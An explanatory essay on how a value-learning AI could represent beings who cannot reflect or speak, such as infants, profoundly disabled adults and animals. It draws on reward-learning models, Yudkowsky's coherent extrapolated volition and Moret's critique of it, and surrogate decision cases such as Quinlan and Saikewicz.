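# How a value-learning AI should represent beings who cannot reflect or speak for themselves

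## The question and the terms it needs

In value learning, an artificial intelligence (AI) system infers what to pursue from evidence about what people want, instead of being given goals written by hand. Most of that evidence is what people say and what they choose. Infants, adults with profound intellectual disabilities and animals supply very little of either. They can't tell the system what they value, and many of them have never formed a view about how their lives should go, but the system can still help or harm them. How the system should represent them is partly a problem of AI design. It is also a problem in medicine and law, where doctors, families and judges have long had to decide for patients who can't decide for themselves.

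Suppose a hospital uses an AI to draw up care plans. One of the patients is a woman of forty who has never spoken and, as far as anyone can tell, has never thought about next year. Her hip is slowly coming out of its joint. An operation would probably spare her years of worsening pain, at the price of several weeks of severe pain that nobody can explain to her. She pulls her arm away from needles. She likes music, and she settles when her sister sits with her. The AI has to recommend for or against, and there are four views about what it should ask:

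1. What would people want done for her, once they had the facts and had thought it over?
2. What would she choose herself, if she could understand the choice?
3. What would be best for her?
4. What does she show that she wants now?

The answers can differ. If we go by what she shows, she has already refused, at least as far as needles go, but a surgeon might well say that operating is best for her.

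### What value learning takes as evidence

The most far-reaching version of the idea is ambitious value learning. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines it as learning an explicit utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes) from human behaviour and having the AI maximise it. The hope is that an AI with the right function could do better for people than they could for themselves.

How does behaviour become evidence about a utility function? Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating every piece of feedback as a choice. To read it, the AI needs the set of options the person was choosing among. It also needs a "grounding function", a rule that turns each option into a course of action the AI could take. Take somebody who switches off a robot. She could have pressed the button or done nothing. Pressing it corresponds to the robot stopping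 where it was, and doing nothing corresponds to the robot carrying on, so the AI learns that stopping was better. The model then assumes that people pick better options more often, though not always:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the option the person picked, and the sum runs over every option c′ she could have picked. The AI is trying to learn the reward function r, ψ is the grounding function, and β measures how reliably the person picks what is better by her own standards. The AI starts with a prior, its initial belief about which reward functions are likely, and updates it by Bayes' rule with each choice it sees. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this formula to model demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

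Now put the woman in the hospital through it. A statement such as "I'd rather have the pain now" would tell the AI a great deal, and she makes no statements. For the rest, a convenient checklist comes from Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, who define six kinds of explicit feedback. She can't give a rating, since a score from one to ten means nothing to her, and a nurse who scores her facial expression is supplying the nurse's judgment. She can make some comparisons, between two songs or two drinks, but not between two futures. A demonstration asks for an example of the best behaviour, which she has no way to stage. Descriptions, and preferences between descriptions, ask her to judge features of a situation in general terms. That leaves corrections, such as pushing a robot's arm to a better position, and here she does give something, because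 pulling away from a needle is much the same act. (Metz and colleagues found that all six kinds could train useful reward models, but they generated the feedback by computer from a reward function they already had. Their tests don't tell us how well the method copes when the source is a person, let alone a person like her.)

Even the pulling away is hard to interpret. The woman's options were presumably to pull away or to hold still, but it is unclear whether pulling away expresses a preference for a minute without the needle or for a life without the operation. Jeon and colleagues say that when someone pushes a robot away, the robot should learn about her preferences in general and not just move its arm. The AI can ask a speaking adult how far to generalise, but for this woman the designer has to decide in advance. Jeon and colleagues also warn that guessing at a set of options nobody stated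 is risky, since a wrong guess gives a wrong reward function.

If β is zero in the formula, every option is equally likely whatever the reward function is, so observing this woman's choice doesn't change the AI's beliefs about her reward function. The less an AI can treat a being's behaviour as choice, the more its conclusions about that being come from the prior, which the designers wrote. More data of the same sort doesn't obviously help. The definition of ambitious value learning allows unlimited data, even from placing a person in any simulated situation with false memories to see what she does. For this woman, that might yield endless records of her reaching and flinching but no considered opinion about next year.

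The values of adults who can speak are also hard to represent. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the research, found that the field uses "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for what an AI should match, and that people struggle to express their values in words without concrete examples.

### What the AI could aim at

Those words mean different things, and the differences matter for a being who can't speak. The value specification problem is the question of which values an AI should be given, and whose. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, by the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), sets out six possible targets for alignment.

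| Target | The AI does... | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what I tell it to do | A way of giving orders |
| Intentions | what I mean it to do | A purpose behind the order |
| Revealed preferences | what my behaviour shows I prefer | Behaviour |
| Ideal preferences | what I would want if rational and informed | Wants that better reasoning could correct |
| Interests | what is objectively best for me | A life that can go well or badly |
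| Values | what it morally ought to do, by an individual's or a society's standards | Reflection by somebody |

The definitions are in the first person, which suits Gabriel's focus on one person with one AI but leaves out beings who cannot reflect or speak for themselves. Instructions and intentions don't always require reflection. A toddler who says "juice!" gives an instruction and means something by it, but an instruction about hip surgery does require reflection. Ideal preferences require it most clearly, because they are the preferences a being would have after reasoning well. Values also require reflection, though other people can do the reflecting. Only revealed preferences and interests apply directly to a being that has never reflected.

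Both have problems. Gabriel points out that many reward functions fit any given behaviour, and that behaviour is informative only about choices someone has actually faced. The woman has never had to choose between pain this month and pain in ten years. He also notes that an AI serving interests still needs a principle for whose interests count. He asks whether those of animals and of people not yet born do, but leaves the question open. Four years later, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) returned to the same six targets in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. They reported that current practice relies heavily on human preferences, and they left systematic treatment of animals and future generations to later work.

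AI companies have made their own choices from the list. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) favours good values and judgment over strict rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which models follow the Spec together with instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The woman in the hospital is not OpenAI, a developer or a user, so any protection she gets under such a scheme has to come from somebody else's instructions or from rules the company wrote.

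### Three choices designers can't leave to the AI

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) argues that the designers of an AI that acts on a society's combined ethical views must make three choices before it starts: standing (whose views count), measurement (how the AI finds out what those views are) and aggregation (how it combines them). Even a clever system therefore can't be left to work out for itself whom to listen to. A process can revisit these choices later, but only by using the answers it began with. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

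Baum mostly writes about views, which a being like the woman may not have. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret restates the three choices to cover morally relevant interests as well, so that they apply to the woman.

The first question is standing, or whose values the AI should count, and it matters in practice. About a quarter of all humans are under fifteen. Baum thinks leaving them out may not make a huge difference so long as their parents count, since parents invest so much in their children. He is much more concerned about livestock, because robots that learned their values only from humans might continue the cruelties of factory farming. Robots that also learned from the animals might find ways to treat them better.

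He cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. It found discount rates ranging from minus 6 percent, at which later gains and losses count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which later ones count for nothing. Some of that spread came from what people were weighing, such as money or health, but much of it seems to have come from how the researchers measured the rates. The hip operation trades pain now against pain later, so a designer who used a typical human discount rate in place of the woman's could decide for or against the operation, depending on which study the rate came from.

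Aggregation is difficult even among people who vote. Three voters who rank three options differently can produce majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A. Counting how strongly each person feels can avoid this, but then the AI has to compare strength of feeling between people. In the hospital, that could mean weighing the woman's terror of the ward against her sister's hopes, or the needs of the next patient on the surgeon's list, when she is the only one who can't report how much it matters to her. All three choices are also open to abuse, which Baum discusses in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*.

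### Which beings are silent, and what evidence there is

In medical law, capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Judges in older American cases call a person who has capacity "competent". Beings without capacity differ a good deal in the evidence an AI can use to represent them.

The formerly competent are people who had capacity and lost it. A man with advanced dementia may have left letters, a record of decades of choices, friends who remember his opinions, and perhaps an advance directive, a signed statement of the treatment he would want. His present behaviour is also evidence of what he wants, and it can conflict with the earlier evidence. In *Alignment*, a set of Stanford course slides, Moore and Gottlieb imagine someone who signs a directive asking for euthanasia if she ever loses her mental acuity, then loses it and is perfectly content.

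People who have never been competent have no such record. For the woman with the bad hip, the evidence consists of her behaviour, what doctors can measure in her body, medical knowledge about hips, and what her sister and carers have learned to recognise in her over the years. This can be a lot of evidence, and her tastes may be well known, but none of it is her own considered judgment about surgery.

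Infants provide even less evidence (crying, feeding, sleep), and they have hardly any history to interpret it by. Most infants will gain capacity, however, and the child may one day be able to say whether she is glad of what her parents and doctors did. But her testimony will come too late to guide the decision, which will also have helped to form the person giving it.

Animals can't tell us what they value. People can watch them and scan their brains, but Baum notes that designers don't know what it is like to be a cow or a frog, so they would have to build sweeping assumptions into any system that inferred a cow's values from its behaviour. Relatives and carers trying to infer the values of a disabled woman who can't speak for herself have the advantage of being the same species as her.

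Nobody can survey, observe or scan beings who are not yet born. Baum suggests that the only method left may be a proxy, meaning an existing person who tries to describe the views the absent being would have. Someone must then decide who gets to be the proxy. Whether some possible beings, such as technologically enhanced "posthumans", ever exist could also depend on whether the AI's designers gave them standing.

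### Standards for deciding on another's behalf

A surrogate is a person who decides for someone who lacks capacity. Law and medicine have given surrogates several standards to follow.

Under substituted judgment, a surrogate decides as the person would have decided if they had capacity. You do this on a small scale when you order for a friend who is late to dinner and choose the dish she always has, even if you think the fish is better. The standard applies most easily to people who once had capacity, though some American courts have applied it to people who never did.

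Under the best interests standard, the surrogate decides what is best for the person. A parent who puts an exhausted toddler to bed despite loud protests is acting on this standard.

The UN disability convention refers instead to a person's will and preferences, which means working out what the person wants from everything they express or have expressed. A carer applies this standard when she switches off the radio because she sees a man turn his head away from it.

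AI researchers reached an idea similar to substituted judgment by another route. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) distinguishes what a person decides from what the person wants in a deeper sense, which he calls volition. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his decision is to take box A and his volition is to take box B. Extrapolated volition is what a being would want if it knew more, reasoned better and understood itself better. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the everyday example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring her the lemonade because you think she would ask for it if she knew there was no orange juice.

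Some extrapolations go much further than the lemonade example, and Yudkowsky measures their distance by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At short distance, she would agree as soon as she heard it. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument before she agreed, and at long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. For a woman who understands no explanations, even "have the operation, it will hurt less later" is a long-distance extrapolation.

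Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal for what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should do with all these volitions. It would act on what the extrapolated volitions of existing humans agree on and hold back where they conflict. Arbital again gives a household example, in which someone who can bring only one kind of juice to two people who want some picks one that both would like and that isn't poisonous. The extrapolation base, the set of beings whose volitions the AI extrapolates, consists of every living human, including very young children, so the woman in the hospital belongs to it too. It leaves out animals, partly because the proposal isn't meant to win their agreement.

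## First view: extrapolate only humans and let their concern cover the rest

CEV is the most developed version of the first view. It extrapolates only humans, so what happens to a cow depends on how much the extrapolated humans care about cows. The woman with the bad hip counts as one human among billions, so she too depends mostly on other people's concern.

People can hold this view and still believe that animals matter. In 2004 Yudkowsky listed keeping chimpanzees in cages among the ordinary practices that people might one day see as crimes. He planned to start from humans and let their extrapolated volitions decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. The dispute is over whether it is safe, or fair, to leave that decision to humans.

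### The case for humans only

On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives three replies to people who ask why the base shouldn't include all mammals.

Yudkowsky argues against including other mammals from the start partly because the people who include them could be mistaken, and the mistake could be permanent. If mammals ought to have a say, he argues, almost everybody would agree after enough thought, and humans' extrapolated volitions would then bring them in. If almost everybody wouldn't agree, he concludes that including mammals wasn't right in the first place. This argument relies on his theory of ethics, in which what is right, for a given speaker, is what that speaker would want after ideal reflection. Someone who thinks a pig's pain would matter even if no amount of reflection convinced humans of it has no reason to accept his conclusion.

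He also points out that you can care about an animal's welfare without trusting what it would want if it were vastly more intelligent. The extrapolated animals might outvote humans and choose a world in which they ruled as God-Emperors over other, suffering animals. A commenter on *Moral Alignment*, a forum post in favour of aligning AI with all sentient beings, asks whether a half-human, half-spider CEV would be better than a human one, given what spiders like to do to prey in their webs.

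The remaining reply is about fairness between people. Some people care a great deal about animals and others don't, so a programmer who builds animal protection into the AI takes a side. Yudkowsky would rather give each person an equal share of influence over the future and let those who care about animals use some of theirs on behalf of animals. He compares people who disagree about values to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program their own number into an AI, but both could agree to an AI that weighs the evidence.

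Yudkowsky puts the most weight on fairness, because the team building the AI could use the other two replies to justify extrapolating only itself. It could say that including everybody might be a mistake, that its own extrapolated volitions would correct the mistake if leaving others out was one, and that strangers may want something horrible. The team can't safely act on this reasoning because other people would object, and might fight for control of the AI. Other mammals don't sponsor the project or allow it to go ahead, and they won't get angry about it. He therefore calls "Everyone alive gets a share" a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without much negotiation because it stands out.

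An unsigned comment at the foot of the Arbital page casts doubt on whether this option stands out by listing several rivals. Bob wants equal weight for every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight in proportion to present influence. Evelyn, who has many children, wants a share for future generations. The commenter adds that equal shares are an odd way to prevent conflict, since they would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved.

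### People who can't object either

A wish to avoid fights explains why Yudkowsky excludes nonhuman mammals, but it doesn't obviously explain why he includes infants, uncontacted tribes and patients frozen in the hope of revival. None of them can support or oppose an AI project. He gives four reasons for including them. Ignoring the wishes of powerless living people seems more like being "a jerk" than ignoring those of the dead. They will be around in the future that the AI shapes. Their relatives might take offence if they were left out. Including them also keeps the boundary simple.

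Being around in the future can't be what separates humans from other animals, because a young tortoise has a better chance of seeing the next century than most adults do. Offence doesn't separate them cleanly either. Plenty of people would take offence on behalf of their dogs, while a disabled orphan whom nobody visits may have no one to take offence for her. As for being a jerk, Moret answers that leaving out animals is just as unfair as leaving out powerless humans. He suspects that it feels different only because of whom society currently takes seriously. If people had settled the matter long ago by what felt acceptable, they would have left out many powerless humans too.

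The remaining argument for extrapolating only humans is simplicity. Moret says that extrapolating a single person would be simpler still, and nobody thinks that would be better. He is right that simplicity doesn't make a proposal morally good, but it is useful in a bargain. Hardly anyone disputes who is a living human, whereas biologists still argue over which invertebrates can feel. Excluding some humans would also give others with little power reason to fear being excluded next, a fear that excluding pigs doesn't raise among voters.

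Yudkowsky's position is consistent if the boundary is a treaty among humans. But then infants and the woman in the hospital are included because other people need a clear line. If they are included because it would be indecent to ignore them, it's hard to see why it would be decent to ignore animals. He uses both reasons, but only the first supports excluding animals.

Yudkowsky's treatment of the dead fits the treaty reading. He leaves out the physicist Leo Szilard, although Szilard was human and his extrapolated volition would probably be no stranger than anyone else's. Yudkowsky reasons that the living can vote to include Szilard, and that Szilard can't object to being left out.

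In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky worried that infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease might not want rescue, as most people would define it, if they were extrapolated purely as individuals. A six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an adult human (that plan comes from its genes and parents), so a literal extrapolation might turn a baby into some kind of super-infant. This was one of his reasons for extrapolating humanity collectively, so that the majority could overrule such a result. He therefore includes infants despite the same risk that he cites as a reason for leaving out other mammals.

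Numbers may partly explain why infants and animals are treated differently. Infants are a small part of humanity, while animals with one share each could outvote all humans. This is a good objection to giving every animal a full share, but it doesn't rule out giving them a small one.

### How a minority could protect animals

If animals depend on human concern, it matters how much concern is enough. According to Arbital, CEV is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky borrows a "parliamentary model" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised for people torn between moral theories. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, and if one decision matters greatly under a theory, its delegates can use much of their limited influence on it. In CEV, extrapolated people take the place of the theories.

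Suppose a hundred people each have a hundred points to spend across all questions about the future. Five of them care intensely about ending factory farming and spend 60 points each on it. The other 95 mildly prefer to keep it and spend 2 points each. The minority wins by 300 to 190, but each of its members has only 40 points left for everything else they want. If the others cared enough to spend 4 points each, the minority would lose by 380 to 300.

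So the protection depends on how much the majority gains from harming animals. Yudkowsky thinks it would gain little in a world with a superintelligence, and that even a small part of the population could therefore be decisive. This is plausible for meat, since a superintelligence could presumably make excellent steak without using cows. In 2004 he similarly wrote that a strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent, and that the AI should be slow to act on "yes" and quick to listen to "no". By the end of that paper he had demoted these rules because he thought they might make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design with something better.

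Bargaining also needs a starting point, which is what happens if nobody agrees. In a correction added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a serious problem in Bostrom's original version. There, each party has a random chance of becoming dictator if the talks fail. Imagine that 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. Count a heaven as +1, nothing at all as 0 and the hell as −100. Even if every other dictator would build a heaven for all, the value of failed talks to an ordinary person is

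0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

An ordinary person would therefore rather have nothing than take the gamble. The 1 percent can demand the entire future in exchange for not making a hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

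The correction rules out one starting point without choosing another, and for animals the choice could be decisive. If failed talks leave the world as it is, factory farms continue, and the people who object must offer concessions to get them closed. If failed talks leave everyone forbidden to harm sentient creatures, the people who want factory farms must offer concessions to be allowed them. The starting point therefore determines who has to make concessions, even when humans' opinions of the animals are the same. Since CEV holds back where volitions conflict, somebody has to decide what holding back means for a hen already in a cage.

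In 2004 Yudkowsky also considered what would happen if most people's concern were too narrow. He imagined that only a fifth of humanity was nice. The rest might pass a rule letting anyone do anything with their own computing power, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them, since those who voted for it would lose nothing by it. He called this a real possibility, but thought that tinkering with the design to exclude it would be dangerous.

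The Arbital page is more favorable to adding a check. The AI would first extrapolate everyone, then extrapolate only the project's contributors, whose extrapolated selves could approve or reject the result. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power to. If they rejected the second result too, the AI would shut down. Yudkowsky designed the check with enslaved artificial people in mind, but it could also stop a future that was terrible for animals if the contributors' extrapolated selves cared enough. Animals would still depend on human concern, but from a smaller group of people.

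### Russell's version

The computer scientist Stuart Russell reaches a similar position in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). According to Moret, Russell claims that human preferences already include the well-being of animals, and that this may be enough once an AI, which is less short-sighted than people, acts on them. Moret also attributes to him the claim that it's hard to justify humans building an AI that cares about animals directly, since it would then care about them more than humans do.

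The first claim is strongest where people harm animals because they overlook the consequences of their choices. A shopper may sincerely want hens to have decent lives but still buy the cheapest eggs, because she sees the price and not how the hens are kept. An AI that considered the consequences and served all her preferences might well find her eggs from a farm that treats its hens better. But the AI's foresight wouldn't help the hens if she already knew how they were kept and didn't mind.

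The second claim gives some reason to object to an AI company that wants to impose its own opinion of hens on everyone else. But it assumes an AI should care only as much as humans do now. Men in a society that neglected women could have used the same reasoning to justify building an AI that cared about women only as much as the men did.

### Extrapolating only men

Moret's main argument compares extrapolating only humans with extrapolating an even narrower group, such as only men ("men-CEV") or only the chief executive of the first company to build such an AI ("CEO-CEV"). Under men-CEV, women's interests would count only to the extent that men cared about them after ideal reflection. Reflective men might care about women as much as about themselves, but most of us would still reject the proposal if we could extrapolate everybody instead, because we wouldn't want to stake women's futures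 on that possibility. Moret thinks we should be equally unwilling to stake animals' futures on the reflective concern of humans, and that we therefore have strong reasons to prefer SCEV, his proposal to extrapolate all sentient beings.

Moret thinks animals are in a worse position under human CEV than women would be under men-CEV. People tend to care more about those who are close to them and like them, and animals are less like men than women are. Humans have also caused animals immense suffering for what he calls the almost negligible benefit of taste. If men kept women in conditions like those of factory farms and killed nearly all of them before adulthood, anybody in that world would be more pessimistic about men-CEV than we are in ours. So the existence of factory farms, he argues, should make us more pessimistic about human CEV.

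How much more is debatable. Farms show what people do when meat is cheap and the animals are out of sight, while CEV is based on what people would want after a great deal of thought. Yudkowsky could say that reflection is meant to correct this sort of behavior. Moret also worries that humans might spread wildlife to other planets because they love nature, and so multiply the suffering of wild animals. They might also run detailed simulations, for research or amusement, containing minds able to suffer. Yudkowsky's point that few people would gain much from cruelty is less reassuring here, since people could do all this harm while wanting something harmless.

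Moret concludes that human CEV carries a "non-negligible" chance of suffering on an astronomical scale. He doesn't estimate the probability, but argues that the outcome would be so bad that a modest one is enough. He reasons similarly about the worry that we might be wrong about mammals, and thinks a real chance that a being can suffer is reason enough to include it.

He also finds a tension among Yudkowsky's replies. If including animals could lead to strange and terrible results, then including them must change what the AI does, so it can't also be true that their interests will get the same consideration whether or not they are in the base. Yudkowsky could answer that he never promised them the same consideration, only whatever humans would give on reflection. This answer is coherent but much less reassuring than saying that animals will be covered anyway.

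*Moral Alignment* describes taking comfort for years in the assumption that animals would be included because humans care about them. It then describes beginning to imagine an AI that was faithful to human wishes and ignored factory farms, shrimp and insects because many people do.

### Whether concern can come from anywhere but humans

Some replies to that post reject Moret's framing of the question. The commenter Habryka argues that a place in the base has nothing to do with moral status: "It's a question of power, and associated need to coordinate, not caring." On this view, everyone would ideally like an AI that followed their values alone, but they agree to share because they need one another's cooperation to get anything built. Nobody needs a cow's cooperation, but anyone who cares about cows will have that concern in their own extrapolated volition, and cows will get their share of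 the future through it.

Supporters of this view can challenge anyone who wants the AI to do more for animals than extrapolate human concern for them. If you care about animals, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) already counts that concern. If nobody cares about them, it is unclear where the concern would come from. If you care and your neighbour doesn't, you need to explain why he should let you build your concern into the AI, since a devout person could demand on the same grounds that it obey scripture.

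Another commenter replies that leaving out animals is like including Americans but not foreigners, and then hoping the Americans care about foreigners. A further objection is to Habryka's premise that the base should be whoever you have to bargain with. On that premise, company staff and heads of state would get far more than an equal share, and a baby would get nothing. Habryka answers that simple principles are easier to check and agree on, that "one living human, one vote" is the simplest available, and that complicated alternatives encourage a race to build the AI first. This returns to the idea of a treaty, and to the same doubt about whether the powerful would sign one that gave everyone equal shares.

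The fact that people argue from human values for including animals doesn't show that including them is pointless. The men who voted to give women the vote acted on men's values, and because of those values they chose to stop relying on men's values alone. Where a concern comes from is a separate question from whom a decision procedure should consult. A human who cares about animals and doubts that other humans care enough has a good reason to want animals counted directly, though her neighbour also has a good reason to suspect her of adding voters to get the outcome she wants.

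They also disagree about timing. Habryka sees no need to make an irreversible decision now and would leave the status of animals to a superintelligence running CEV, because it would be better placed to judge. The other side worries that extrapolating only humans may itself be irreversible, since animals could be included later only if the extrapolated humans chose to include them.

Relying on human concern to protect animals requires three assumptions. The first is that reflection would make most people care about animals, or at least leave a minority determined enough to give up other things to protect them. The second is that the bargaining would start from a position that gives that minority a chance. The third is that nobody would strongly want anything that happened to hurt animals. None of these assumptions is needed if one holds, as Yudkowsky's ethics allows, that if reflective humans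 wouldn't protect animals, it wasn't right to demand that they do.

Moret must assume that this last step is wrong. He takes it as widely accepted that any being that can have good or bad experiences matters morally, and he stays neutral on whether moral truths exist independently of what anyone wants. Readers who agree with him about which beings matter can follow his argument without settling that question, but the argument gives other readers no reason to start caring. He must also assume that an AI could extrapolate a squirrel and that the result would be better than Yudkowsky's God-Emperors. His proposal also needs other people to tolerate it, and he concedes that where decision-makers strongly prefer human CEV, campaigning for the wider version could provoke a backlash that left animals worse off than if nobody had tried.

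## Second view: do what each being would choose if it could

Moret's proposal belongs to the second view, on which an AI should do for each being what that being would choose for itself if it could. The woman with the bad hip can't weigh up an operation, but the AI would still try to work out what she would choose, rather than use her sister's answer or humanity's. Judges were trying to do this for other people long before anyone thought of having a machine do it. They called it substituted judgment and first applied it to decisions about money.

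### From estates to hospital beds

*Tipping the Scales* (Skinner, 1999) traces substituted judgment to the English law on "idiots" and "lunatics". The law then used "idiot" for someone who had never had his reason and "lunatic" for someone who had lost it and might get it back. The Crown could keep the profits from an idiot's land for as long as he lived, but it had to spend a lunatic's income on him and his household, and return his land if he recovered.

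In 1816 the niece of a Mr Hinde, who had lost his reason, asked the Lord Chancellor, Lord Eldon, for a larger share of the surplus income from Hinde's estate. Eldon was inclined to agree but had no power to give Hinde's money away. So he considered what Hinde would probably do if he were able to act, and decided that Hinde wouldn't want his relatives "sent into the world to disgrace him as beggars". Hinde had had lucid periods, but Eldon didn't ask what he had thought of his niece during them. Skinner describes the decision as resting on the preferences of a hypothetical reasonable lunatic.

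Later judges wanted evidence about the particular person. In 1844 a New York court refused an allowance to a man's stepdaughter after hearing that he had never thought her entitled to his support. In 1870 an English court gave a woman's poorer relatives money from her estate because she had said, while well, that she wanted to provide for them. In 1888 another English court turned down six cousins of a rich old bachelor. Before he lost his reason, he had paid three of them small allowances and the others nothing, and the judges took this as evidence of how generous he meant to be.

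All these requests came from relatives who wanted money, though later courts describe the doctrine as a form of respect for the individual.

The Kentucky Court of Appeals extended substituted judgment to medicine in 1969. Jerry Strunk was twenty-seven and had never been competent. His older brother Tommy was dying of kidney disease, and Jerry was the only relative with a compatible kidney. A lower court found that losing his brother would hurt Jerry more than losing a kidney, and the Court of Appeals allowed the operation, holding that the doctrine covered "all matters touching on the well-being of the ward". Jerry had no lucid past to consult, as the standards of the nineteenth-century cases required, so the judges returned to Eldon's method.

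Seven years later, in *In Re Quinlan* (1976), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered whether Karen Ann Quinlan's respirator could be switched off. She had stopped breathing one night in April 1975, aged twenty-one, for reasons that nobody established. Brain damage left her in a persistent vegetative state, in which she slept and woke but had no awareness of anyone around her, and the respirator kept her breathing. Her father asked to become her guardian, with the power to have it removed. Her doctors, the hospital, the county prosecutor and the state opposed him. According to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, people disagreed at the time over whether removing the respirator would be homicide, and even those who thought it might be acceptable faced hard questions about who should decide and by what test.

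The judges imagined Karen "miraculously lucid for an interval", and aware that she would soon return to the same condition. They had no doubt that she could then refuse the respirator under her constitutional right of privacy, as a competent patient dying of cancer could. They thought the state's interest in keeping her alive weakened as the treatment became more invasive and the chance of recovery smaller. Brain damage had stopped her from using her right, but they didn't think she should lose it. They decided that the practical way to preserve it was to let her guardian and family judge whether she would refuse, and to act on their answer. The court also required her doctors to find no reasonable possibility that she would regain awareness, and a hospital ethics committee to agree.

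This argument is attractive. A patient who can speak may refuse what her doctors recommend. If the doctors' recommendation always prevailed once patients lost capacity, people would lose their say just when others had the most power over them.

The court's handling of the evidence is less convincing. Karen had reportedly told friends, when talking about other dying people, that she wouldn't want extraordinary measures to prolong her life. The judges found these remarks too remote and impersonal to show what she would choose. They let her father decide, observing that the overwhelming majority of people would make the same choice for themselves. So they set aside the most direct evidence of what Karen thought and relied on her family's opinion and a guess about what most people would want.

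### Joseph Saikewicz

What if the person never had any opinions about such things? The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977) concerned Joseph Saikewicz, a sixty-seven-year-old man with a profound intellectual disability who had lived in state institutions since 1923. He was strong and generally healthy, but he communicated through gestures and grunts and couldn't tell doctors whether he was in pain. In April 1976, they found that he had an acute form of leukemia that is always fatal. His two sisters, the only relatives anyone could trace, preferred not to get involved.

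Chemotherapy produced a remission in 30 to 50 percent of patients. For a man of Saikewicz's age, the trial judge put the chance at 30 to 40 percent, and a remission would probably last between two and thirteen months. (On appeal, the officials who had brought the case cited studies that cast doubt on whether patients over sixty did worse, but the trial judge had never seen them.) Multiplying the chance of remission by its length gives an average of between two and a half weeks and five months in remission. Treatment would have meant nausea, anaemia, a risk of fatal infection and spells on a drip for twelve or twenty-four hours a day over as many as five days. Saikewicz would probably have pulled the drip out, so staff would have had to restrain him, which carries a risk of pneumonia. Without treatment he would die within weeks or months, probably without pain.

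The judge also found that most people who can make an informed choice about chemotherapy accept it. *Medical Decisionmaking for Incompetent Persons* (Dunphy and Cross, 1987) reprints part of the hearing, in which he began by saying, "I am inclined to give treatment." One doctor then said that Saikewicz was unable to cooperate. Another said that Saikewicz flailed at people who approached him in the hospital. His court-appointed guardian pointed out that the drugs might kill him sooner than the leukemia would. The judge said, "Maybe I should change my judgment," and he did. Dunphy, a probate judge, and Cross present the exchange as an example of how readily judges defer to doctors. In the part they reprint, nobody asks what Saikewicz would have wanted.

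The higher court upheld the decision in July 1976. Saikewicz died without pain or discomfort that September of pneumonia, a complication of the leukemia. The court published its reasons the following year.

The court's main reason was equality. A competent person may refuse treatment that would cause much suffering and, at best, extend life briefly. The court held that insisting Saikewicz always receive treatment others may decline would place a lower value on him as a human being. The state therefore had to give him the same choice, and somebody had to make it for him as he would.

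Most people with Saikewicz's illness choose treatment, but the court did not take this to show what he would choose. People who accept chemotherapy know what the pain is for, and, as the guardian put it, "their hope makes it tolerable". Saikewicz would not have understood the reason for the pain, so he would not have had that hope. For a fair comparison, you would have to ask people whether they would agree to something unfamiliar and painful, in a strange place, perhaps under restraint, for a benefit they couldn't understand. By contrast, anybody with Karen Quinlan's injuries would have been as unaware as she was, so what most people would want in her condition was some guide to what she would want.

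The court then said that the decision should be the one the incompetent person would make if competent, but "taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual". This means imagining a Saikewicz who understands leukemia, its treatment and the odds, and who also knows that the real Saikewicz, who would undergo the treatment, understands none of them. The New Jersey judges had similarly imagined Karen as lucid but about to return to her condition.

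Here is how the court dealt with the factors the trial judge had listed.

| Factor | The trial judge counted it | The higher court's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Most people accept chemotherapy | For | Relevant only after allowing for his incapacity |
| He might live longer | For | As weighty for him as for anyone |
| His age | Against | Relevant to his medical odds but not to the value of his life |
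| Side effects, low odds of remission, certain suffering | Against | Anyone would weigh these carefully |
| He couldn't cooperate | Against | Special to him, and so essential |
| The quality of life possible for him | Against | Unacceptable as a measure of what his life was worth; acceptable if it meant pain and disorientation from the treatment |

His inability to cooperate weighed heavily in the court's reasoning. It had come up at the hearing as a practical difficulty for the staff, but the opinion treated it as part of his own point of view, since he would be frightened without knowing why and holding him down would make it worse. That seems a fair reading of his situation. The court was more generous in reinterpreting the trial judge's phrase "quality of life," which had referred to the patient's life after a successful remission.

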